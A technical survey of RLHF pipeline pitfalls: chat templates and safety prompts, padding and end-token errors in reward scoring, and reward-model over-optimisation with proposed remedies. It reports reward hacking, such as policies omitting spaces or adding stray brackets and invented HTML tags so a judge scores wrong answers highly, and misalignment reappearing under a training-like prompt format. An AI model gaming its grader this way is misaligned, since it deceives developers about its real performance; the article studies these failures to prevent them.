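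Cao and colleagues compared datasets rather than templates, but they found where in the prompt the change occurs. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before, even in models that now complied with most harmful requests. At the last token of the template, where the model computes the first token of its answer, the two groups were much closer together, with a median of 38 percent of the original separation remaining in the models with weakened refusals. That token comes right before the answer in every training example, so it is a natural place for fine-tuning to have an effect. This can't fully explain the earlier result, because Llama 2's simple chat template ends in the same marker with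 or without the safety prompt.

A system prompt used only in training can also be useful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the prompt already elicited Spanish during training, there was less pressure on the model to learn to use Spanish by default.

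Behaviour that disappears when the prompt changes may still be present in the model. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned (hostile or deceptive, for instance), but this rose to 25 percent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour returns most strongly when a prompt puts the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produced, and that similarity of wording is a poorer predictor. A developer who changes the template between training and deployment should therefore test the model in the training format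 as well.

Safety prompts can also make models less useful. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), adding one to Qwen3.5-27B raised its refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0 to 78.5 percent, but also raised its refusals of safe requests from 13.2 to 24.0 percent. Meta's prompt had cut the original Llama 2 model's GSM8K accuracy from 20.3 to 6.5 percent, and Meta later stopped using it by default. None of these newer experiments varies whether a safety prompt is used in training or only at test, as Lyu and colleagues did, so their method has only indirect support on models from 2025 and 2026.

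### Keeping the training and production templates identical

Poolside's reinforcement learning system passes token IDs between its programs instead of text, because converting an agent's earlier turns to text and back can change the IDs. A separate renderer therefore assembles the conversation during training, and its output can drift from the chat template that customers use. Poolside reports that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade the deployed model, but gives no figures.

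To prevent this, Poolside added a setting to the production template that copies the model's output into the assistant's turns exactly as sampled. After every generation step, the system renders the whole conversation using the production template with this setting on, converts the stored token IDs back to text, and asserts that the two strings are identical. A stray space therefore triggers an error at the first step where it appears, instead of a drop in quality after release. Engineers can still change the renderer and the template independently.

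Poolside says this eliminates the risk of a mismatch at deployment, which is a slight overstatement. The check compares text, so it can miss differences between token IDs that decode to the same text. With the setting on, it also can't test how the template would rebuild an earlier reply from separate parts, such as reasoning and tool calls, if the deployed product stores replies that way.

The model's output needs the same care, because a parser has to split it into reasoning, answer and tool calls. Poolside found faults in two parsers for the inference engine vLLM. One checked whether the model had finished reasoning by searching the entire prompt for a closing reasoning tag. Poolside's template keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, so the parser could find an old tag and treat the current reasoning as finished. The other was written for text arriving one token at a time. When several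 tokens arrived together, it silently dropped whatever followed a boundary marker. This looked as if the model had misused its special tokens, so a team that saw only the parsed output might have retrained the model unnecessarily.

For its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI replaced the Jinja template with a code library called Harmony, partly because Jinja handles tool calls badly. According to Lambert, the library has one function that renders conversations for training and another that renders them for generation, so both stages can use the same maintained code.

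## End tokens, padding and the position where the reward is read

A reward model's score normally comes from the EOS token, so the code has to find that token in a batch of answers of different lengths. Picking the wrong token raises no error, because the model outputs a number at every token.

### Scores before the end of the answer

The layer that turns a language model into a reward model acts on each position separately. The preference loss uses only the number at the EOS token, so nothing in training fixes the meaning of the others. Huang and colleagues print these numbers for a summary that ends "leave me alone?":

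| Token | " leave" | " me" | " alone" | "?" | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only 0.65, the score at the EOS token, is a valid reward. The network processes text from left to right, so the score at a token can't depend on anything after it. If the EOS token were missing, the policy would receive a reward of 0.24 for the same words. If the question mark were missing too, the reward would be −1.83.

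An error of that size can make GRPO lower the probability of the best answer in a group. Suppose four answers should score 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05 (the last three scores are invented). The best answer should have an advantage of 1.16, but if it alone loses its last two tokens, its advantage becomes −1.48.

Huang and colleagues found that the scores before the EOS token were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. Reading the score before that token therefore tends to lower the reward, by an amount that depends on the word where the text stops.

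### How code finds the position

Programs pad the shorter sequences in a batch either on the right, after the answer, or on the left, before the prompt. Generation usually needs left padding, because the model continues from the last position. An attention mask has a one for each real token and a zero for each padding token.

The table applies three rules to the tokens "France", "?", "Paris", "." and EOS, plus three padding tokens. Each cell gives the token where the rule would read the reward.

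| Rule | Right padding, separate token | Left padding, separate token | Right padding with EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the tokens that don't have the padding ID and go to that position | EOS | "?" | "." |
| Take the rightmost token that doesn't have the padding ID | EOS | EOS | "." |
| Count the ones in the attention mask and go to that position | EOS | "?" | EOS |

None of them works in all three cases. Taking the rightmost position where the attention mask is one would.

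Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used open library, treats a reward model as a text classifier with one output. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) changed how the library's classifiers find the last non-padding token. The change left out BioGPT, a model for biomedical text, which used the old method until June 2026. When inputs were padded on the left, BioGPT's classifier read a token before the last one and returned "silently wrong logits and loss", according to Sun in *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`*.

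The library's current code, in the file *modeling layers*, uses the second rule. It also raises an error when given more than one text at a time if the model has no padding token. The developer then has to choose a padding token, and EOS is the most convenient choice. Lambert's sample reward model uses the third rule, which is correct as long as the padding is on the right. NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL* describes a training library that always pads on the right, so a text's length is enough to find where it ends.

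Switching the side of the padding does little harm by itself. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on right-padded text and then scored rollouts with left-padded prompts, adjusting the attention mask to match. For their largest model, the average score differed by about 0.0005 between the two layouts.

If padding and a real token share an ID, code can't tell them apart by ID alone. Transformers used to warn about right padding whenever a prompt ended in the padding ID, which caused false alarms for Qwen3. The check now uses the attention mask where there is one, as *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* explains. Adding a separate token just for the reward also avoids the ambiguity. Huang and colleagues cite the researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that OpenAI's newer systems do this.

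### One fault through every stage

Many training scripts set the padding token equal to EOS. This first causes problems in supervised fine-tuning, where the program leaves padding out of the loss. If it recognises padding by its ID, it also leaves out the real EOS token. For the answer "Paris.", the loss then covers the word and the full stop but not the EOS token after them, so the model isn't trained to end the answer there. The logged loss looks normal because it excludes that token.

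Huang and colleagues advise against padding with the end token and warn that the resulting model often keeps writing. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) pads with a reserved token or the token for unknown words for the same reason. The mechanism is clear, but neither paper trains a model both ways to measure the size of the effect.

The same setting changes where the reward model's score is read. Under the second rule in the table, the score is read at the full stop for both chosen and rejected answers. Training still works because the new layer learns to score at whatever position the code selects, but a score read at the full stop can't depend on whether an EOS token follows. If another program later reads the score at EOS, it will use a position where the model was never trained to score.

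In reinforcement learning, the policy generates tokens until the sampler cuts it off at the length limit. If the reward model learned to score at EOS, the reward for such an answer is undefined, but the code still returns a number. Huang and colleagues show two summaries from a base model that break off mid-sentence and score −6.72 and −7.42. Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only tokens that the policy samples, so if no rollout contains an EOS token, no update rewards the policy for stopping, even though low scores like these should discourage running on.

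The opposite mistake is to pad with EOS and keep all of the padding in the loss. This mainly affects diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks of fixed length instead of writing from left to right. *VoidPadding* (2026) derives when it goes wrong. Let $F(m)$ be the share of training answers with at most $m$ tokens. At position $i$, the training target is EOS whenever the answer has already ended, which happens with probability

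$$p_i(\text{EOS})=F(i-1)$$

When EOS is also used as padding and more than half of the training answers have 200 tokens or fewer, EOS is the most common token at position 201 and everywhere after it. A model that has learned these frequencies will give EOS the highest probability at those positions, even for a question that needs a long answer. *VoidPadding* gives padding its own token. *BackPlay* (2026) keeps EOS as padding but trains the model to predict only the first 16 copies after each answer, and reports that this was enough to stop answers from ending early.

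### A fixed score for unfinished answers

When an answer has no EOS token, Huang and colleagues ignore the reward model and assign a constant reward of −1. This gives every answer a defined reward and penalises those that overrun. An earlier OpenAI project did something similar, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the summarisation pipeline they were rebuilding did too. Their final models reliably ended their summaries, but these models also had a separate padding token, and they did not test the constant on its own.

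The constant assigned to unfinished answers has to be lower than the rewards for finished ones. Huang and colleagues shift the reward scale so that human-written reference summaries average zero, but a model's own summaries can score much lower. In two of their examples, a large reward model scored finished summaries from a small SFT model at −3.42 and −3.99. If an unfinished answer scored −1 on that scale, the policy would get a higher reward by not stopping.

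The remedy also works only if some answers end. If all four answers in a GRPO group overrun, they all receive −1, so the update doesn't favour EOS. A fixed score can therefore correct a policy that sometimes fails to stop, but it can't easily repair one that never learned to stop. This failure is easy to notice in the logs because the reward stays at exactly −1.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in its TRL training library, describes a corresponding setting that subtracts a constant from the score instead of replacing it. Overrunning the limit then lowers the score wherever the scale is centred, but the score before the penalty is still undefined. With a penalty of 1, the example summary would earn −0.76 if the limit fell after the question mark and −5.63 if it fell after "leave". Hugging Face recommends the penalty but leaves it off by default.

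### Why developers disable dropout

PPO also assumes that running the same weights on the same text twice gives the same probabilities. Dropout, a common training technique, breaks this assumption by randomly switching off some of the network's units on each pass, which adds noise to both the probability ratio and the KL penalty. Suppose "Paris" gets a probability of 0.45 on the pass that records the old policy and 0.55 on the pass that computes the update. The ratio is 1.22, outside the usual clipping range, even though no weight has changed.

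Huang and colleagues therefore disable dropout in PPO and, for consistency, in fine-tuning and reward modelling. They explain why but don't compare runs with and without dropout.

### The RewardBench case

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the chosen answer in a pair the higher score. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes an investigation that began when a user complained that accuracy changed with batch size. The accuracy of beaver-7b-v1.0-cost was 42.9 percent at a batch size of one, 47.6 percent at two and 48.0 percent at three, with the same data and labels each time.

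The investigation found several faults across more than one model. In a reward model based on Mistral 7B, the tokenizer was set to add an EOS token, but when a text exceeded the maximum length, the tokenizer cut it on the right and removed the token. In one printed batch of five sequences, two end in ordinary text and begin with a doubled beginning-of-sequence token. The maintainers switched truncation off and moved the padding to the left, which made the results vary less.

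In another test, a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of network, gave five copies of the same text scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. Interconnects attributes this to how the library handles DeBERTa batches, though active dropout would produce the same pattern.

Some variation remained after the fixes. Interconnects attributes it to numerical effects in the models, which higher-precision arithmetic reduces but doesn't remove, and estimates an error of 1 to 3 percent in most accuracy results. The effect depends on the gap between the two scores in a pair. A strong reward model with an average gap of 2.64 had an accuracy between 76.4 and 77.6 percent across three batch sizes. The beaver model's average gap was about −0.1, so tiny changes could reverse the order of the scores in many pairs.

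The user had also run the beaver model with the wrong chat template. With the correct template and a batch size of one, its accuracy was 45.2 percent, and the mean scores were 3.61 for chosen answers and 3.77 for rejected ones. With the wrong template, accuracy was 46.6 percent, but the means fell to 2.68 and 2.77. The post is inconsistent about whether the runs with the wrong template included the other fixes, so part of the drop in the means may come from those fixes. It is not very surprising that accuracy barely changed, because the model estimates how harmful an answer is, which has little to do with general preferences, and an accuracy already near 50 percent has little room to fall.

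### What an accuracy test misses

The shift in the means is still a useful warning, because accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher and may not change. If both scores fall by 0.9, their order and the Bradley-Terry loss stay the same. Such a shift doesn't affect GRPO either, as long as it is equal for every answer in the group.

If unfinished answers get a fixed score of −1, a template that lowers every reward model score by 0.9 can make them score higher than finished ones. A mediocre finished answer that should score −0.3 would get −1.2, so the policy would get a higher reward by overrunning the length limit. The reward model would pass the same accuracy test with or without this shift.

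Preference tests also tend to present both answers in the same condition, such as both with an EOS token. In a group of rollouts, one long answer may lose its EOS token while three short ones keep theirs, so the error affects only the long answer's score. A more sensitive test would score a fixed set of texts with both the reward model's training code and the reinforcement learning code, then compare the two scores for each text.

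### Reward models with a different tokenizer

Developers sometimes train a policy from one model family against a reward model from another. Their token IDs then aren't interchangeable. For example, EOS is ID 0 in Huang and colleagues' tokenizer but ID 2 in the Mistral model that Interconnects examined. A program that passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model could score scrambled text without raising an error.

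Hugging Face's TRL library converts the answer to text and tokenizes it again for the reward model. In its 2026 GRPO code (*grpo_trainer.py*), the conversion to text normally drops the special tokens, including EOS. For chat data, the code then applies the reward model's own template, which usually adds a closing marker after the reply, so an answer cut off at the length limit reaches the reward model looking finished.

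For plain text, the code adds no special tokens, so even a finished answer arrives without EOS. A reward model that learned to score at EOS would then return the equivalent of 0.24 instead of 0.65. If the reward model's tokenizer has no padding token, the trainer uses EOS for padding. The library's rule then skips EOS even when the text ends with it, and reads the score at the token before it.

The same code handles the policy's own tokens more carefully. It builds the loss mask from each answer's length before padding, so the real EOS token stays in the loss even if padding has the same ID. It also logs the share of answers that end in neither EOS nor padding, and can optionally exclude them from the loss. The excluded answers' rewards still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation, so they affect the other answers' advantages.

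These checks depend on the right EOS token, which the tokenizer and the model's configuration store separately. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* includes a function that copies a template from one model to another and sets both values to match.

### Length limits from different datasets

Answer lengths can also differ between stages. The summaries in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning data have at most 53 tokens, and the same limit applies to the policy in reinforcement learning, but answers in the preference data run to 169 tokens. The reward model therefore learned partly from answers longer than the policy is allowed to write. If it favours longer answers, training pushes the policy to write up to the limit, where its answers may be cut off before the EOS token. This concerns a minority of the preference data, since the median length is 32 tokens for chosen answers and 30 for rejected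 ones.

The token limit also depends on the tokenizer. OpenAI's original pipeline allowed 48 tokens, counted with its GPT-2 tokenizer. The same reference summaries need up to 53 tokens with the tokenizer that Huang and colleagues used. If they had copied the 48-token limit, the policy could not have finished a summary as long as the longest examples it learned from.

Prompts also have a length limit, and cutting tokens from the end of an overlong prompt would remove the "TL;DR:" that signals where the summary should begin. Huang and colleagues instead drop the last paragraph of the Reddit post and keep the "TL;DR:". In one example, this shortens a prompt from 519 tokens to 449, under a limit of 512.

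TRL's PPO trainer still has a default answer length of 53 tokens. Developers who use it for chat without changing that number will cut off most answers longer than a short paragraph.

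## Reward models scoring text unlike their training data

Even with the right template and the score taken from the right token, a reward model can misjudge text that is unlike its training data. Reinforcement learning makes this likely because the answers in the preference data come from the SFT model or a mix of earlier models, and the policy moves further from those answers with every update.

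### How the scores go wrong

In a hypothetical example, an answer's true quality rises by one point for each reason it gives, up to five, and falls by one point for each reason after that. The SFT model nearly always gives between one and five reasons. A reward model that can only learn a straight line fits those answers perfectly by adding one point per reason.

Early in reinforcement learning the scores are right, and the policy learns to give more reasons. When most answers have five reasons, the reward model still adds a point for a sixth, so the update makes a sixth more likely. At ten reasons the score is 10 and the true quality is 0, though the logged reward has risen the whole time.

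If a reward model scores a few unusual answers too high and a few too low, the policy learns to write the ones that score too high.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard experiment for studying it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They trained small reward models to imitate a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human annotators. They then optimised a policy against a small model and measured how its reward scores diverged from the gold model's.

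In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with one-billion-parameter models, the smallest size they used, the over-optimised policy learned to leave out spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. Both runs earned a higher total reward, even with the KL penalty included, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. An SFT model almost never writes without spaces, so the preference data contained little such text for training the reward model. Drift from the SFT model may not be the only cause, because the smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of preference pairs, compared with 73 and 77 percent for the two larger sizes.

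### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain over-optimisation as covariate shift, the statistical term for fitting a model to inputs from one distribution and using it on inputs from another. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ for the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with weights $\phi$ on pairs of answers written by $\pi$. With unlimited pairs from the SFT model, training would find $\phi_{\text{SFT}}$, the weights with the lowest loss on those pairs. The best weights for updating the current policy are $\phi_{\text{now}}$, which have the lowest loss on that policy's own answers. By definition,

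$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi_{\text{SFT}})\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi_{\text{now}})$$

The two sides are typically equal only at the first update, while the policy is still the SFT model. After that, more pairs from the SFT model bring the estimate closer to $\phi_{\text{SFT}}$, which is the wrong target, so the estimate is statistically inconsistent. The policy gradient computed from it is generally inconsistent too, so even unlimited data and training may not lead to the best policy.

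The argument depends on misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, it would have the lowest loss for every policy, and training on enough data from the SFT model would find it. In the invented example, quality rises and then falls as the number of reasons increases, so a straight line can't fit it. A line fitted to answers with five to ten reasons slopes downwards, which is correct in that range but wrong for answers with fewer reasons.

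Misspecification may not be the main problem in practice, because a network with a billion weights is far more flexible than a straight line. A flexible model can also be wrong about ten-reason answers because its training data contains too few of them. Both faults produce the same rising reward, but only the second is a shortage of data, which reusing the old pairs cannot fix.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

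New comparisons of the current policy's answers would remove the mismatch. Ackermann and colleagues consider them too costly and slow, so they reuse the old pairs and multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. The annotators' choice cancels out of the ratio because it depends on the two answers, regardless of which model wrote them. If $\tilde\phi$ are the weights fitted in this way to $N$ pairs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

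$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}(\tilde\phi)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi_{\text{now}})\ \le\ 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C_l\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $W$ is the largest importance weight, $C_l$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is relative to the amount of data. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so the estimate is consistent again.

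In practice, $W$ can vary so widely that a few pairs would dominate the loss. If every token in two 53-token answers is 10 percent more likely under the current policy, the pair's weight is $1.1^{106}$, or about 24,000. If every token is 10 percent less likely, the weight is about 0.00001. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001, which turns these two values into 1.01 and 0.99. They acknowledge that this reintroduces some bias, and it also leaves very little of the correction that the theorem describes.

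Weights also can't make up for missing examples. If 1 percent of the SFT model's answers give more than five reasons, only about one pair in 10,000 contains two such answers.

The theory requires retraining the reward model after every policy update, but Ackermann and colleagues retrain it only once every 100,000 rollouts. They tested the method on Reddit summaries and short chat instructions. A gold reward model labelled 278,496 pairs and later judged the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of each policy's answers that the gold model rated above the dataset's reference answers.

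| Task and policy | SFT model | Standard RL | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages results over several seeds. When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for Pythia 1B summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

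Much of the gain probably comes from moving the reference policy forward, which the method does each time it retrains the reward model. In a one-seed comparison, standard PPO won 59.6 percent of the time, PPO with only the moving reference won 67.5 percent, and the full method won 71.7 percent. The new reward model therefore accounts for about 4 of the 12 points, and standard PPO results at this size varied by 2.7 points between seeds. The comparison also has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of retraining.

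Retraining more often made the results worse, contrary to what the theory suggests. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value model restarts with each retraining and is inaccurate at first.

The clearest evidence for the importance weights themselves comes from a toy task in which the policy picks a point in two dimensions and the reward model has only four hidden units. Standard PPO improved at first and then got worse, while three rounds of reweighting with the weights at full strength produced a policy close to the best possible.

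### How large the error can become

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on the error. They put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and compare two values of the training objective, $J_{r_\phi}$ with the reward model's scores and $J_{r^\star}$ with the true reward:

$$\big|J_{r_\phi}(\theta)-J_{r^\star}(\theta)\big|\ \le\ C(\theta)\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}},\qquad C(\theta)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2\big(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}}\big)}$$

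$L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on text like its training data. $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and answers in that data, and $D_\theta$ is the distribution that the current policy produces. The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows quickly when the policy often writes text that was rare in the training data.

Suppose answers with more than five reasons make up 1 percent of the training data and half of the policy's output. Then $C$ is about 5. If the typical error in training was 0.05, the policy's average score can be wrong by 0.25. This happens if the reward model is wrong by 0.5 on answers with more than five reasons and exact on all others.

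The bound soon becomes useless as answers get longer, because the mismatch multiplies across tokens. If each token contributes a factor of 1.1 to $C^2$, $C$ exceeds 20 billion for a 500-token answer, although no error on this scale can exceed 1. $L_{\text{train}}$ also can't be calculated from preference labels alone, because it depends on the true reward. The bound is more useful for showing where the error comes from. More preference data can lower $L_{\text{train}}$, and data closer to the current policy lowers $C$. Tang and colleagues recommend both but don't derive how to divide a budget between them.

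### Mismatched answers, prompts and base models

Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the prompts and one for the answers. Developers can fix a mismatch in prompts before training starts by using the same kinds of prompt in both stages, but a mismatch in answers grows during the run.

Some of the mismatch in answers exists from the start, since preference data often comes from many models. In Huang and colleagues' dataset, the training split has 47 pairings of models and the validation split has 241. Their smallest reward model's validation accuracy was 50.8 percent on one batch of annotations and 77.1 percent on another. The batches have little documentation, so they may also have differed in difficulty.

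The bound has no factor for the base model, even though two reward models fitted to the same pairs can make different errors on new text if they started from different weights.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these mismatches matter. The benchmark has about 1,900 prompts covering topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three others, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

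They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine standard tasks. Tülu 3's developers had used the same preference data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the resulting model scored 60.3. The last column below covers a different set of tasks, on which each reward model chose the best of 16 answers from the SFT checkpoint.

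| Reward model starts from | Preference data | Runs | Benchmark score | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, with preferences flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

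The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score from 54.1 to only 54.5, while one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Among the nine matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy, and all nine policies did about as well as DPO. A low benchmark score was still a useful warning, since the three lowest-scoring reward models produced three of the weakest policies.

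One comparison isolates the effect of the starting model fairly well. The policy reached 56.4 with a Llama-based reward model, and 59.5 and 60.3 with two Tülu-based ones that used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and use the same tokenizer, so a difference in post-training alone was enough to cause the drop.

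Reward scale might explain part of this gap, because a given KL penalty restrains the policy less when the scores are more spread out. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty, and the gap remained.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank text from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. They tested this on 977 prompts with answers from eight models. A Llama-based reward model could therefore push a Tülu policy towards Llama's style at the expense of quality, though they didn't test whether this caused the drop.

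The evidence on prompts is weaker. The two runs with only Skywork data used different prompts for the reward model and for PPO, but the compared answers also differed. The Tülu data includes answers written by the Tülu SFT model and has 270,000 pairs, compared with Skywork's 80,000. Any of these differences could explain the loss of one to four points. Adding the Tülu data to Skywork's removed the loss.

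### Why best-of-N selection still followed the benchmark

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and average task performance.

The model that writes the answers never changes in this setting, so there is no drift. Picking the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence from the original model of at most $\ln 16-15/16$, or about 1.8, compared with 50 and 85 in Huang and colleagues' failed runs. Only the order of the scores matters, so their scale has no effect. The task is also similar to the benchmark's, which is to find the best of four answers.

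The Llama-based reward models ranked highest in best-of-16 selection, above every Tülu-based one. They therefore judged the SFT model's answers well, and their failure in PPO must have developed during training.

The correlation partly depends on which model generated the answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model made little difference.

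Using a reward model to pick the best of several answers can also over-optimise. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, increased the number of candidate answers from 1 to 32. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates rose. They also trained policies with different reward models and had the public compare the results. Among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

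### Penalising steep rewards

Three of the authors behind the reweighting method later tried leaving the reward model alone and changing the policy update. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a penalty for steepness from the average reward $J$:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

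The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is large where a small change to the policy's weights changes the reward a lot, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. For instance, a stray bracket should hardly affect an answer's quality, so a score that jumps when one appears is probably wrong. The penalty steers the policy towards regions without such jumps.

They prove a version of this claim for actions that are continuous numbers, under the assumption that similar actions have similar true rewards. Text is discrete and has no obvious measure of similarity, so the proof doesn't cover language models directly. The method can also miss errors that aren't steep, as in the invented example, where the score rises by one point per reason, with no sudden jump to penalise.

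The trainer applies the penalty by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it and computing the gradient again on the same rollouts. In one setup the extra computation lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by only about 1 percent.

On chat instructions, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model won 59.2 percent of comparisons with the reference answers when trained with this penalty. It won 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. For the two smaller models, the advantage over the KL penalty was only 1.6 points. The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately. The first penalty helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of three reward models, periodically resetting the reference policy did slightly better.

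### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels on current answers | New answers, new labels and retraining | Theory, with indirect experimental support | Slow and expensive with human annotators |
| Reweighting old pairs | 19 percent more running time | Higher win rates in six settings, mostly with one seed | Needs the SFT model's probabilities; adds no new examples |
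| Several reward models | Training and running each one | Improvements in three papers from 2024 | Models with the same data can share errors |
| Gradient penalty | About 1 percent more time in one setup | Beat a KL penalty with three kinds of grader, on models up to 3B | Misses errors that aren't steep |

Labelling new answers addresses the cause most directly, but none of these experiments compares it with the alternatives. The best support for it is indirect. In Malik and colleagues' runs, reward models did better when their data included answers from the policy's starting checkpoint. In most of the reweighting experiments, a gold reward model supplied the labels, so labelling new answers would have taken little effort and provided a useful comparison.

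Ackermann and colleagues (2025) tested a substitute for real labels. A program sampled ten new answers to each prompt, grouped them by meaning and treated an answer from the largest group as the preferred one. This did worse than standard PPO in three of four settings, so new answers are not enough without reliable judgements of them.

Reward models trained on the same preference pairs often disagree on unfamiliar text. A trainer can therefore use several reward models, known as an ensemble, and lower the reward where they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

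Reweighting is usable in the fewest cases because it requires the probability of every training answer under the model that wrote it. Developers often lack these probabilities for public datasets that pool answers from many models. Relabelling current answers is the better first choice for a team that can get reliable labels from a strong model. The gradient penalty adds little enough computation to try alongside relabelling.

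### When the grader is a rule or a judge model

A rule-based checker has no fitted weights, so the covariate-shift argument doesn't apply to it. It can still be wrong about answers its author didn't expect, but its errors stay the same throughout the run, and a developer can read the code and fix them. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that such checkers usually need a known correct answer and often give feedback only at the end of the reasoning. Reward models can fill these gaps, but many become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

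A judge model has a training distribution, and the policy can move away from it. Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared a rule with a judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received the correct answer along with the policy's reply and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems the policy solved.

| Grader and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
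|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent when it was trained on the judge's scores. In such runs, the policy learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which earned high scores for wrong answers. The judge was given the correct answer each time, so a reference answer is not enough to keep a judge accurate.

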